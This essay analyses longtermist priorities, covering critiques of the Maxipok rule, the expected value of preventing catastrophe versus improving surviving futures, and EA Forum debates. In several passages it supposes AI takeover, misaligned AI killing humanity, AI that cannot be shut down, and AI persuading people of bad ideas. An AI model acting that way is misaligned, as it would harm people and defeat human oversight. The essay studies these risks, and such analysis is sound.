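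However, people who disagree about $F$ may disagree only about the best feasible future. Suppose two people agree on what civilisation will be like if it survives and how good that would be, but the first thinks the best feasible future is nine times as good as the second does. The first might then estimate $F$ at 10% and the second at 90%. They have equal reason to prevent extinction, because doing so would save the same civilisation in either case. The person with the lower estimate has more to gain from improving that civilisation.

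Forethought gives another reason why preventing a catastrophe may be less valuable than $F$ suggests. In its example of a world that may be well run (2% risk, $F$ of 19%) or badly run (38% risk, $F$ of 1%), $F$ is 10% on average. But if we learn that someone has averted a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the world is probably badly run. The probability of this is $0.38/(0.38 + 0.02) = 0.95$, so the expected value of the future they saved is

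$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.19 = 0.019.$$

At 1.9%, one point of survival is worth about a fifth of what it seemed to be.

This calculation assumes that the intervention would prevent the same proportion of catastrophes in both worlds. If it lowered the risk by one percentage point in each, the future it saved would be worth 10% on average after all. A high risk could also go with a high $F$. If AI can become far more capable without additional computing power, it may become dangerous very quickly, which makes a takeover more likely. But people could also get more value out of every computer, so preventing a takeover would save an unusually valuable future. Forethought thinks the effect in its example is probably stronger, but admits that this is debatable.

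### Concentrating power to prevent an AI takeover

A conflict like the one in Strong World Government could arise over who builds the most powerful AI. A project with no rivals might be less likely to lose control of its systems than several developers in a race, because it could stop to test them without falling behind. But it would also give whoever ran it enormous power. Forethought warns that a dictator who was secure for only ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and by then might have AI that could enforce the regime forever. It recommends distributing power over advanced AI so that no one country or company dominates.

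Suppose, with invented numbers, that several developers would run a 20% risk of an AI takeover that leaves nothing of value. If there is no takeover, there is a 10% chance of a permanent dictatorship. A single project would reduce the risk of takeover to 12% but raise the chance of dictatorship, if there is no takeover, to 40%. A dictatorship is worth 0.3. Free futures are worth 0.6 on average, and none loses as much as 60% of the value.

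| | Several developers | One project |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 20% | 12% |
| Permanent dictatorship | 8% | 35% |
| Probability of losing at least 90% of value | 20% | 12% |
| Probability of losing at least 60% of value | 28% | 47% |
| Expected loss | 54% | 58% |

With the cut-off at 90%, catastrophe is less likely with the single project. With the cut-off at 60%, it is less likely with several developers, because the dictatorship then counts as a catastrophe too. The expected loss is also slightly lower with several developers. The single project has an existential impact of about 0.046 (using the 90% cut-off) and a trajectory impact of about −0.079.

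How people define catastrophe can determine what they do as well as what they say. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* counts a global totalitarian regime that never ends as an existential catastrophe, so a follower of Maxipok would reject the single project. But under the definition in *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, a dictatorship worth 0.3 counts as survival, so someone trying only to raise $S$ would accept the project.

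Minimising expected loss avoids having to draw a line, but it requires estimates that are very hard to make. In this example, the single project becomes the better option if its chance of dictatorship without a takeover is below about 27%, rather than the assumed 40%, or if a dictatorship is worth more than about 0.42, rather than the assumed 0.3. Nobody can predict a future dictator's character precisely enough to tell whether 0.3 or 0.42 is closer to the truth.

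### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

This difficulty suggests a defence of Maxipok. A commenter on the forum version of *Against Maxipok* points out that Bostrom called Maxipok at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion". Rules of thumb are not true or false, so the commenter thinks we should judge Maxipok by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people could follow, and one bad answer doesn't settle that.

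The version of Maxipok that MacAskill and Assadi set out to refute is much stronger. It concerns the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, where any action that achieves, for example, 90% of the greatest possible overall impact must also achieve 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. The commenter, who once broadly supported Maxipok, doubts they would have accepted this version even then. Before giving up the rule, they would want practical guidance on finding better actions, and evidence that people who looked for them would do better than people who followed Maxipok.

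Maxipok saves its followers a good deal of work compared with minimizing expected loss of value, because they don't have to decide how much better one acceptable future is than another. But they still have to decide which outcomes count as existential catastrophes, and only extinction is easy to define. In the example of the AI project, the answer depended on whether a dictatorship was bad enough to count.

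The commenter also suggests that the exact line may rarely matter. They suspect that most lock-ins that would predictably move us away from the best outcomes would leave less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. These would be existential catastrophes themselves, so someone following Maxipok would already try to prevent them. The commenter allows for exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that will use its half well and one that won't. Strong World Government is another exception, since it would lose only 5% of that value. If such cases are rare, Maxipok is a good rule of thumb, but the commenter has only an intuition that they are.

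A better argument for Maxipok is that people can agree on it. Another commenter says that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree which values to lock in, or even how to decide. The commenter fears that abandoning Maxipok would lead towards "pivotal acts", in which one group takes a drastic step that settles the matter for everyone. That is a real danger for anyone with a detailed plan for the future. But some of Forethought's proposed measures, such as making countries reauthorise major treaties at intervals or temporarily banning claims to resources in space, do not require shared values. Rival governments might accept these because each fears a permanent arrangement that favours the others, though a government confident of winning probably wouldn't.

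A reader of the newsletter in which MacAskill and Assadi published their summary thinks the main problem with Maxipok is that people can agree to reduce a risk without knowing how. We could try to slow AI down, or press on and hope to solve alignment before less careful developers build something dangerous, and the reader thinks we don't know which is safer. This is a fair objection, but minimising expected loss requires the same judgement, as well as judgements about how each option would affect the value of the future.

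*Beyond Maxipok* traces the rule to the limits of what we can foresee. It suggests that we can usually make specific plans for less than twenty years ahead, and that it is hard to predict anything more than a thousand years away. Most of our actions will have effects beyond that point, but we can't aim at effects we can't predict. Extinction is an exception, because we can be confident that it would be permanent. Preventing it is therefore one of the few things we can do now that will predictably make a difference in the far future.

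Forethought replies that if only extinction had lasting effects, that would support a narrower rule than Maxipok. In that case, even a global dictatorship would eventually fade, so we should aim only to ensure that some civilisation that began with humans survives. AI systems that took over would carry on such a civilisation, so the narrower rule would give us no reason to work on alignment, the highest priority on Ord's list in *The Precipice*. Forethought also thinks other changes can last. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by storing copies of themselves and checking later versions against the originals. One commenter on *Against Maxipok* is less sure, because a system that kept learning might gradually change its understanding of the concepts that define its goals.

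*Beyond Maxipok* keeps the aim of avoiding catastrophe and adds a second, "good reflective governance", meaning a society with good enough values and reasoning to correct its own mistakes and eventually reach a great future. Such a society would tend to last, because it would want later decision-makers to be at least as wise. According to the paper, we don't yet understand such a society well enough to try to build it, and a thoughtful dictatorship could last just as long and miss what is valuable. For now, the paper favors encouraging truth-seeking and cooperation. *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* applies this to AI, and gives higher priority to systems that help people become wiser and cooperate. Someone who followed Maxipok would rank this work low unless it also made a catastrophe less likely.

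*Beyond Maxipok* also considers measures that permanently protect us from a particular risk without otherwise committing us to a direction. The author guesses that these will usually be no better than simply working to reduce the risk. In the Strong World Government case, governments might reduce the risk by monitoring laboratories and stockpiling protective equipment. If they could cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.2% without making the future less valuable, its expected value would be 0.998, higher than with a world government or with no action at all. A strict follower of Maxipok would still choose the world government, because it reduces the risk to zero.

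## Whether partial losses deserve as much effort as catastrophe

People who try to improve the long-term future mostly work on preventing extinction or an AI takeover. Far fewer work on making the future better if neither happens. In August 2025 MacAskill argued that the neglected work deserves roughly the same priority. He compares the two problems by their scale, neglectedness and tractability, a framework that effective altruists use to estimate how much good extra money or labour would do. In the mathematical form that Forethought prefers, which comes from Cotton-Barratt,

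$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% more resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}.$$

The factors on the right are the problem's scale, tractability and neglectedness. Because these are multiplied together, work on a hard problem can still be a good use of money if the problem is large enough and few people are working on it.

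### Scale

MacAskill's illustrative estimates are an 80% chance of surviving ($S$) and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one if we do ($F$). Removing all risk of catastrophe would make survival 20 percentage points more likely, for a gain of $0.2 \times 0.1$, or 2% of the best feasible future's value. If the risk stayed the same but survivors were certain to achieve everything they feasibly could, the gain would be $0.8 \times 0.9$, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising $F$ from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe, since either would raise the expected value to 10% of the best feasible future's ($0.8 \times 0.125 = 1 \times 0.1$).

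In general, ending catastrophe gains $(1-S)F$ and ending the shortfall among survivors gains $S(1-F)$. The difference between them is

$$S(1-F) - (1-S)F = S - F,$$

so the shortfall is the larger problem exactly when $S$ is greater than $F$. Their ratio is the odds of surviving, $S/(1-S)$, divided by the corresponding figure for flourishing, $F/(1-F)$. For MacAskill's numbers, this is 4 divided by 1/9.

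| $S$ | $F$ | Gain from ending catastrophe | Gain from ending the shortfall | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

MacAskill and Trammell think that the shortfall is on the order of 100 times as large a problem as catastrophe.

These ratios compare solving the same percentage of each problem, which can mean very different amounts of change. Removing a hundredth of the risk lowers it from 20% to 19.8%, while removing a hundredth of the shortfall raises $F$ from 10% to 10.9%, making the average surviving future 9% more valuable. The two changes seem unlikely to be equally difficult. One could instead compare equal proportional increases in $S$ and $F$. Since expected value is their product, increasing either by 1% of its current value is worth the same. The reason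 to expect more from work on $F$ is its greater room to rise, since $S$ can increase by at most a quarter, while $F$ could become ten times as large.

The ratio of 36 also depends on how good the best feasible future is, because $F$ is measured as a percentage of that future's value. If the best feasible future were only half as good as MacAskill thinks, $F$ would be 20% and the ratio would fall to 16.

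The ratio is also higher because the worlds that people save from catastrophe are probably badly run. In Forethought's example of a world that may be well run or badly run, the futures saved are worth on average 1.9% of the best feasible future rather than 10%, so ending all catastrophes would gain only 0.38% rather than 2%. Ending the shortfall in both worlds would still gain about 70%, so the ratio would rise from 36 to about 185. MacAskill and Trammell see no strong argument for a similar correction in the other direction, because they have no particular reason to think that successful work on $F$ happens in worlds where survival is unlikely.

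### Neglectedness

Most people don't want themselves or their children to die, so governments and companies will probably spend much more on preventing catastrophe if it becomes clearer that AI or engineered pathogens could kill everyone. To illustrate how much they might be willing to spend, Forethought uses the value of a statistical life, the figure of about \$10 million that US agencies use to decide how much to spend on small reductions in the risk of death. A 0.1% chance of killing all 340 million or so Americans would mean 340,000 expected deaths, so avoiding it would be worth about \$3.4 trillion by this measure. Forethought says "over \$1 trillion" and does not expect anyone to spend that much.

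Almost nobody wants distant galaxies put to their best use, or a misaligned AI to create something worthwhile after killing us, as much as they want to survive. MacAskill and Trammell expect work on these goals to remain extraordinarily neglected, even if evidence of their importance grows. They guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as Survival, after adjusting money and labour for quality.

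Critics questioned the trillion-dollar figure before the August essays appeared, when MacAskill made the same calculation in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written discussion. Christopher Clay replied that the value of a statistical life doesn't reflect public sentiment, since governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease. Tremlett, the host, added that agencies designed this value for much smaller trade-offs, and that the US government would spend far more than \$10 million per person to free a few hostages. They are probably right that we can't scale the value up to a whole country. But the neglectedness argument depends only on the weaker claim that people care more about their own survival than about how well a distant civilisation uses its resources.

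A better objection is that some work on Flourishing has powerful competitors. Tyler John, who advises philanthropists, offered the deliberately cynical view that trying to change humanity's trajectory is a long-term power grab by people with a certain set of values. Many other people want power, and a cause isn't neglected if they are spending heavily to oppose it. He thought this favoured changes that would redistribute power only in the future, since few people compete for power they won't live to use.

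Other parts of the work may not stay neglected for long. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says he rarely needs longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should guide our priorities, to justify the topics Forethought studies, because they could matter enormously within our own lifetimes. That is a good reason to work on them, but many other people share it. Even people who don't care about the far future don't want an AI-assisted military coup. Forethought would reply that a popular cause can contain neglected questions. For instance, many people worry about autocracy, but very few study how AI could help someone carry out a coup.

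### Tractability

Forethought says that if the case for working on Flourishing fails, it will probably be because the work is too hard. For this reason, MacAskill claims only that the work is in the same range of priority as preventing catastrophe, although the scale of the problem might suggest that it is much more important.

The work is difficult partly because of the same lack of public interest that makes it neglected. It is easier to convince people that something they already fear is likely than to make them care about something new. People may also resist for selfish reasons. For example, if AI systems turn out to deserve moral consideration, their owners might still oppose giving them rights that would make the systems less profitable.

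Companies or foundations can do a good deal about catastrophes without anyone else's agreement. They can stockpile protective equipment, build bunkers, develop ultraviolet lighting that kills germs, or pay for alignment research. There seem to be fewer technical fixes for issues such as the rights of digital minds or the ownership of other star systems. These issues usually require regulation, perhaps across many countries, so progress depends on persuading other people to make better decisions.

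Timing is a further problem. Questions such as who owns distant stars may become urgent only after AI is far more advanced, and by then AI systems could do most of the thinking. Work done now might be irrelevant or have unpredictable effects. MacAskill and Trammell accept a large discount for this but think the expected value can remain very high after a 90% reduction. There may also be too little time to build the field before superintelligence arrives. They think the most neglected areas look comparatively better if AI that matches human abilities across the board is at least three years away.

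However, they argue that problems usually differ less in tractability than in scale or neglectedness. Suppose that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of resources solves the same percentage of a problem, and that this is 10% for a typical problem. A problem ten times as tractable would be solved after one doubling, so few large and neglected problems can be that easy. A problem a tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to be 10% solved. Most problems that seem at all tractable should therefore fall between these extremes.

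They also point out that people don't know how tractable an area is until somebody has worked on it. Flourishing covers many areas, and it would be surprising if all of them were hopeless. Sensible proposals might meet little opposition in areas where nobody has strong opinions yet, such as resources outside the Solar System.

MacAskill and Trammell find the history of AI safety most persuasive. They were once very sceptical that anyone could do much about AI takeover, and there was almost nowhere to work or donate apart from two small institutes. Then researchers clarified the problem, machine learning advanced, and people founded organisations that could use money and talent. There are now dozens of places to work. MacAskill and Trammell expect work on Flourishing to develop in a similar way. Just as alignment researchers practise on today's models, people could start with present-day versions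 of later questions, such as which values to give current AI systems and who may mine asteroids. Their decisions might set precedents, and the work would train people for the larger questions.

This history is encouraging because it shows that a field can grow, but it doesn't show that the field will succeed. An organisation can employ excellent researchers for years without making AI takeover less likely. The example is also subject to selection bias, because people remember obscure problems that became important fields more easily than those that never did.

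MacAskill and Trammell guess that, overall, Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than Survival. They conclude that this roughly cancels its greater neglectedness. At the March 2025 symposium, MacAskill had thought that the greater neglectedness outweighed the lower tractability.

If the two do cancel, the difference in scale remains. Multiplying their guesses makes extra work on Flourishing about 100 times as valuable as extra work on Survival, or 10 to 1,000 times if one combines the ends of their ranges. Yet they conclude only that Flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark". Such caution is sensible for a product of three rough guesses, but it also means that the numbers contribute less to the conclusion than they seem to. For the priorities to be equal, Flourishing would have to be 1,000 to 10,000 times less tractable.

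Even very slow progress could matter if the estimates of scale are right. If each doubling of resources solved only 0.1% of the shortfall, a hundredth of the typical rate above, a field that grew a thousandfold would solve about 1% of it. On MacAskill's illustrative numbers, this would be worth 0.72% of the best feasible future, more than a third of the gain from ending all catastrophes. A sceptic would reply that nobody could tell whether such a field had solved 1% of the shortfall, solved none of it or made it slightly worse.

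That uncertainty comes partly from not knowing what the best futures are like. MacAskill thinks it would be a great mistake to commit to a particular vision now. He recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state of society that can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. In such a society the risk of catastrophe would probably be very low, people with many moral views could flourish, and they would make major decisions through careful reflection. Aiming for viatopia is less presumptuous than choosing a particular future, and because it includes lowering the risk of catastrophe, some of the same work would also raise $S$.

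### Whether improvements would last

Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher who took part in Tremlett's symposium, argued that the difference in tractability may come from how long effects last. Extinction is permanent, whereas the effects of improving values and institutions today may fade. He asked whether the case for better futures depends on something locking those values in fairly soon.

But surviving this century may not have permanent effects either. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper, considers a simple model in which every century has the same value $v$ and humanity faces the same risk of extinction $r$ in each one. The expected value of the future is

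$$v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

If the risk is 20% a century, the whole future is worth four centuries like the present one. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth nearly a thousand. However high the risk is, reducing this century's risk by a given fraction is worth that fraction of one century. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut raises the chance of survival by more, but the expected future after survival is shorter. Even if the value of each century grew with the square of time, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in this century alone would be worth less than five times the present century.

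Reducing extinction risk could have astronomical value if we are living through a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will become very low if we survive. The table applies the model to three actions and shows the expected gain from each, measured in centuries like ours. In the right-hand column, the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one.

| Action | Risk stays at 20% | Risk falls to 0.1% |
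|---|---|---|
| Cut this century's risk from 20% to 19.8% | 0.01 | 2 |
| Make this century 1% better | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Make every century 1% better | 0.04 | 8 |

If the risk stays high, an improvement that disappears after a century is worth almost as much as the cut in risk, because humanity probably won't last long enough for it to matter much which benefit lasts longer. If the risk falls, the cut is worth 250 times as much as the temporary improvement. Mogensen's objection is therefore strong only if there is a time of perils. He says the case for longtermism arguably depends on one too. *High risk, low reward* argues that the evidence for a time of perils is weak.

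In both columns, a permanent improvement of 1% is worth four times as much as the cut. MacAskill therefore needs to show that we can make lasting changes to the value of the future. He replied to Mogensen that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Forethought uses "lock-in" to mean that civilisation enters, or starts moving towards, a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. This might happen, for example, if AI systems enforce a constitution or keep a ruler in power indefinitely.

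The settlement of space could also give some groups lasting influence. Whoever holds a star system might be able to defend it even against a much richer attacker. Attackers would have to travel or strike across light-years, while defenders could surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy the resources the attackers wanted. If defenders do have this advantage, the first groups to claim each region could keep it, and their values and forms of government would last as long as their control.

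To have an effect that lasts billions of years, an action today would only have to influence the event that makes something permanent. MacAskill compares this to billiards, where one ball moves another. A decision about who owns an asteroid could set a precedent for rules about planets, and those could shape how people divide up the stars. The first laws about digital minds might similarly influence later ones. However, at each step the effect could disappear or go the wrong way. If a precedent has an even chance of surviving each of five steps, it has about a 3% chance of influencing the outcome. On MacAskill's illustrative numbers, multiplying the gain from ending the shortfall by 3% would reduce the ratio from 36 to about 1.

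Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction this century is at least as likely as lock-in, though he had not thought about it much and said the answer might depend on how lock-in is defined. In January 2026 Forethought made the more cautious claim that lock-in is at least as likely as extinction. These are judgements about unprecedented events, and no one has a good method for testing them. Even a high probability of lock-in would not settle whether efforts to influence it can succeed. If a few people with AI armies are likely to decide what becomes permanent, a decade of careful work on space law could have no effect.

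### When survival is unlikely

If $F$ is 10%, the shortfall is the larger problem as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 90%. But the ratio of the expected loss from the shortfall to the expected loss from catastrophe falls quickly as the risk rises, from 36 at a 20% risk to 9 at 50% and about 2 at 80%. MacAskill accepts that his argument is much weaker for people who think catastrophe is likely.

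The argument fails for someone who thinks alignment is very unlikely to succeed but almost sufficient for a great future. With $S$ at 10% and $F$ at 90%, eliminating the risk of catastrophe would gain 81% of the value of the best feasible future, while eliminating the shortfall would gain 1%. Some people who work on alignment hold a view like this because they expect an aligned superintelligence to help humanity get nearly everything else right. They may agree with MacAskill that a huge amount of value is at stake and still see almost no reason to work on Flourishing.

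Someone might instead think that survival is very unlikely and that survivors would achieve almost nothing. If $S$ and $F$ are both 1%, the two problems are equally large, and it could seem reasonable to work on the more neglected one. But this person would find it especially hard to know what to do, because the worlds where humanity survives would be unusual.

For example, suppose that there is a 90% chance that governments will respond to AI about as well as one would expect, and that humanity then has a 2% chance of surviving. There is a 5% chance that they will respond much better than expected, which gives a 90% chance of survival. There is also a 5% chance that they will start a war that destroys the data centres, which gives a 60% chance of survival. The overall chance of survival is

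$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.6 = 0.093.$$

In about 80% of the cases where humanity survives, governments have done something that had only a 10% chance of happening. Anyone who wants to improve the future given survival has to plan mainly for these cases, in which ordinary economic trends and political habits may no longer apply.

The surviving worlds also differ from one another. Moving power from AI companies to governments might improve a future in which governments proved unexpectedly wise, but do harm in one where humanity survived only because governments blundered into war. Whatever saved humanity might also undo earlier work. For example, a treaty signed this year is unlikely to matter much after a nuclear war or a coup.

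These problems would be less serious if survival depended on something that left the rest of the world unchanged. For example, if it depended only on whether the random starting values of one training run produced a safe AI, the surviving world might look just like the one people had planned for. But most pessimists expect the danger to come from broader causes, such as competition or poor government, so on their view a surviving world would probably look quite different from ours.

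### The debates on the EA Forum

From 17 to 23 March 2025, the EA Forum debated the statement that the next person or dollar would be better used to reduce the chance of "our extinction" than to increase the value of futures where we survive. EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* collects the discussion. *Best of*, the organisers' round-up, shows the final vote in a chart but gives no total. Individual votes ranged from complete disagreement with the statement to strong agreement.

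The vote would be hard to interpret even with a total, because the organisers defined "our" as referring to Earth-originating intelligent life. According to *Announcing*, the post that set out the rules, if AI systems killed every human but were conscious and lived good lives, this would not count as extinction. MacAskill warned during the week that most work on AI safety would therefore count as improving futures where "we" survive. Someone who wanted to spend everything on stopping AI from killing humanity could vote against the statement. One participant who thought AI risk deserved the most attention did vote strongly against it.

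The participants in Tremlett's symposium estimated the chances of very different events. Moorhouse put the chance of literal extinction this century, on the organisers' definition, at much less than 1%, because he could hardly imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI behind. MacAskill guessed a 1% to 5% chance that the extinction of intelligent life from Earth would become inevitable this century. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, gave about a 90% chance that superintelligent AI would wipe out the biosphere unless there is a global moratorium. He doubted that the remaining AI systems would matter morally. Much of the gap between Moorhouse's and Colbourn's estimates may come from whether they count a world containing only AI as survival.

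MacAskill's August argument avoids part of this problem because it classifies outcomes by their value. An AI takeover that leaves a nearly worthless future counts against $S$, whether or not the AI survives. The vote therefore did not test his claim that Flourishing and Survival deserve similar priority.

Other critics doubted that the question was useful. The forum post *jackva's quick takes* argued that few projects predictably affect only the risk of extinction or only the quality of surviving futures, and that broad work to prevent existential catastrophes would generally improve both. It added that debating which matters more could alienate potential allies, who might think it strange to weigh human extinction against missing out on something even better than a good future. Another contributor thought that the activities with the most influence on the quality of the future also made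 it more likely that we would have one.

This is a good objection to treating Survival and Flourishing as rival causes, but people still have to choose what to emphasise within a project. Researchers who study how to stop an AI from seizing power could spend their next year making it easier to shut down, or working out which values it should have if nobody can shut it down. The two readings of doom may favour different choices here, even if both support the project as a whole.

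MacAskill also limits his comparison to the long-term value of the future. This leaves out our special obligations to people alive today, which he says generally favour work on preventing catastrophe (Survival). For example, parents have reason to prevent a pandemic from killing their children, whatever the long-term future is worth.

The Forum returned to the subject in April 2026, when Tremlett (2026), in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, invited readers to discuss the essays and put questions to Moorhouse. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the best futures to a small island that they think we will probably miss. One reader compared society to a ship in uncharted water and asked why we shouldn't just improve the ship so that it reliably reaches better water, since a failed attempt to find the island could leave us with nothing.

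Moorhouse agreed that it might be wrong to gamble everything on a small chance of a great future, for instance by giving one group enormous power and hoping that it chose well. He hoped that aiming for great futures and making gradual improvements would usually involve similar actions, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power. The reader replied that the two approaches can conflict. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus describes cases in which the nearest improvement lies in the opposite direction from the ideal, just as a climber may have to walk away from a nearby hill to reach a higher mountain.

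Participants also disagreed about when to pause AI development. One thought that an international pause would be better in two years than now, and that a pause might do ten times as much good once AI could help with problems such as building wise AI advisers. If people will tolerate only one pause, it makes sense to save it until then. Another answered that pausing now could make a later pause more likely by creating the institutions and a precedent for it. This participant also feared that AI would improve at science and persuasion faster than at philosophy, which offers little training data and no quick way to check answers. By the later pause, AI systems might be better at convincing people of bad ideas about the future than at finding good ones.
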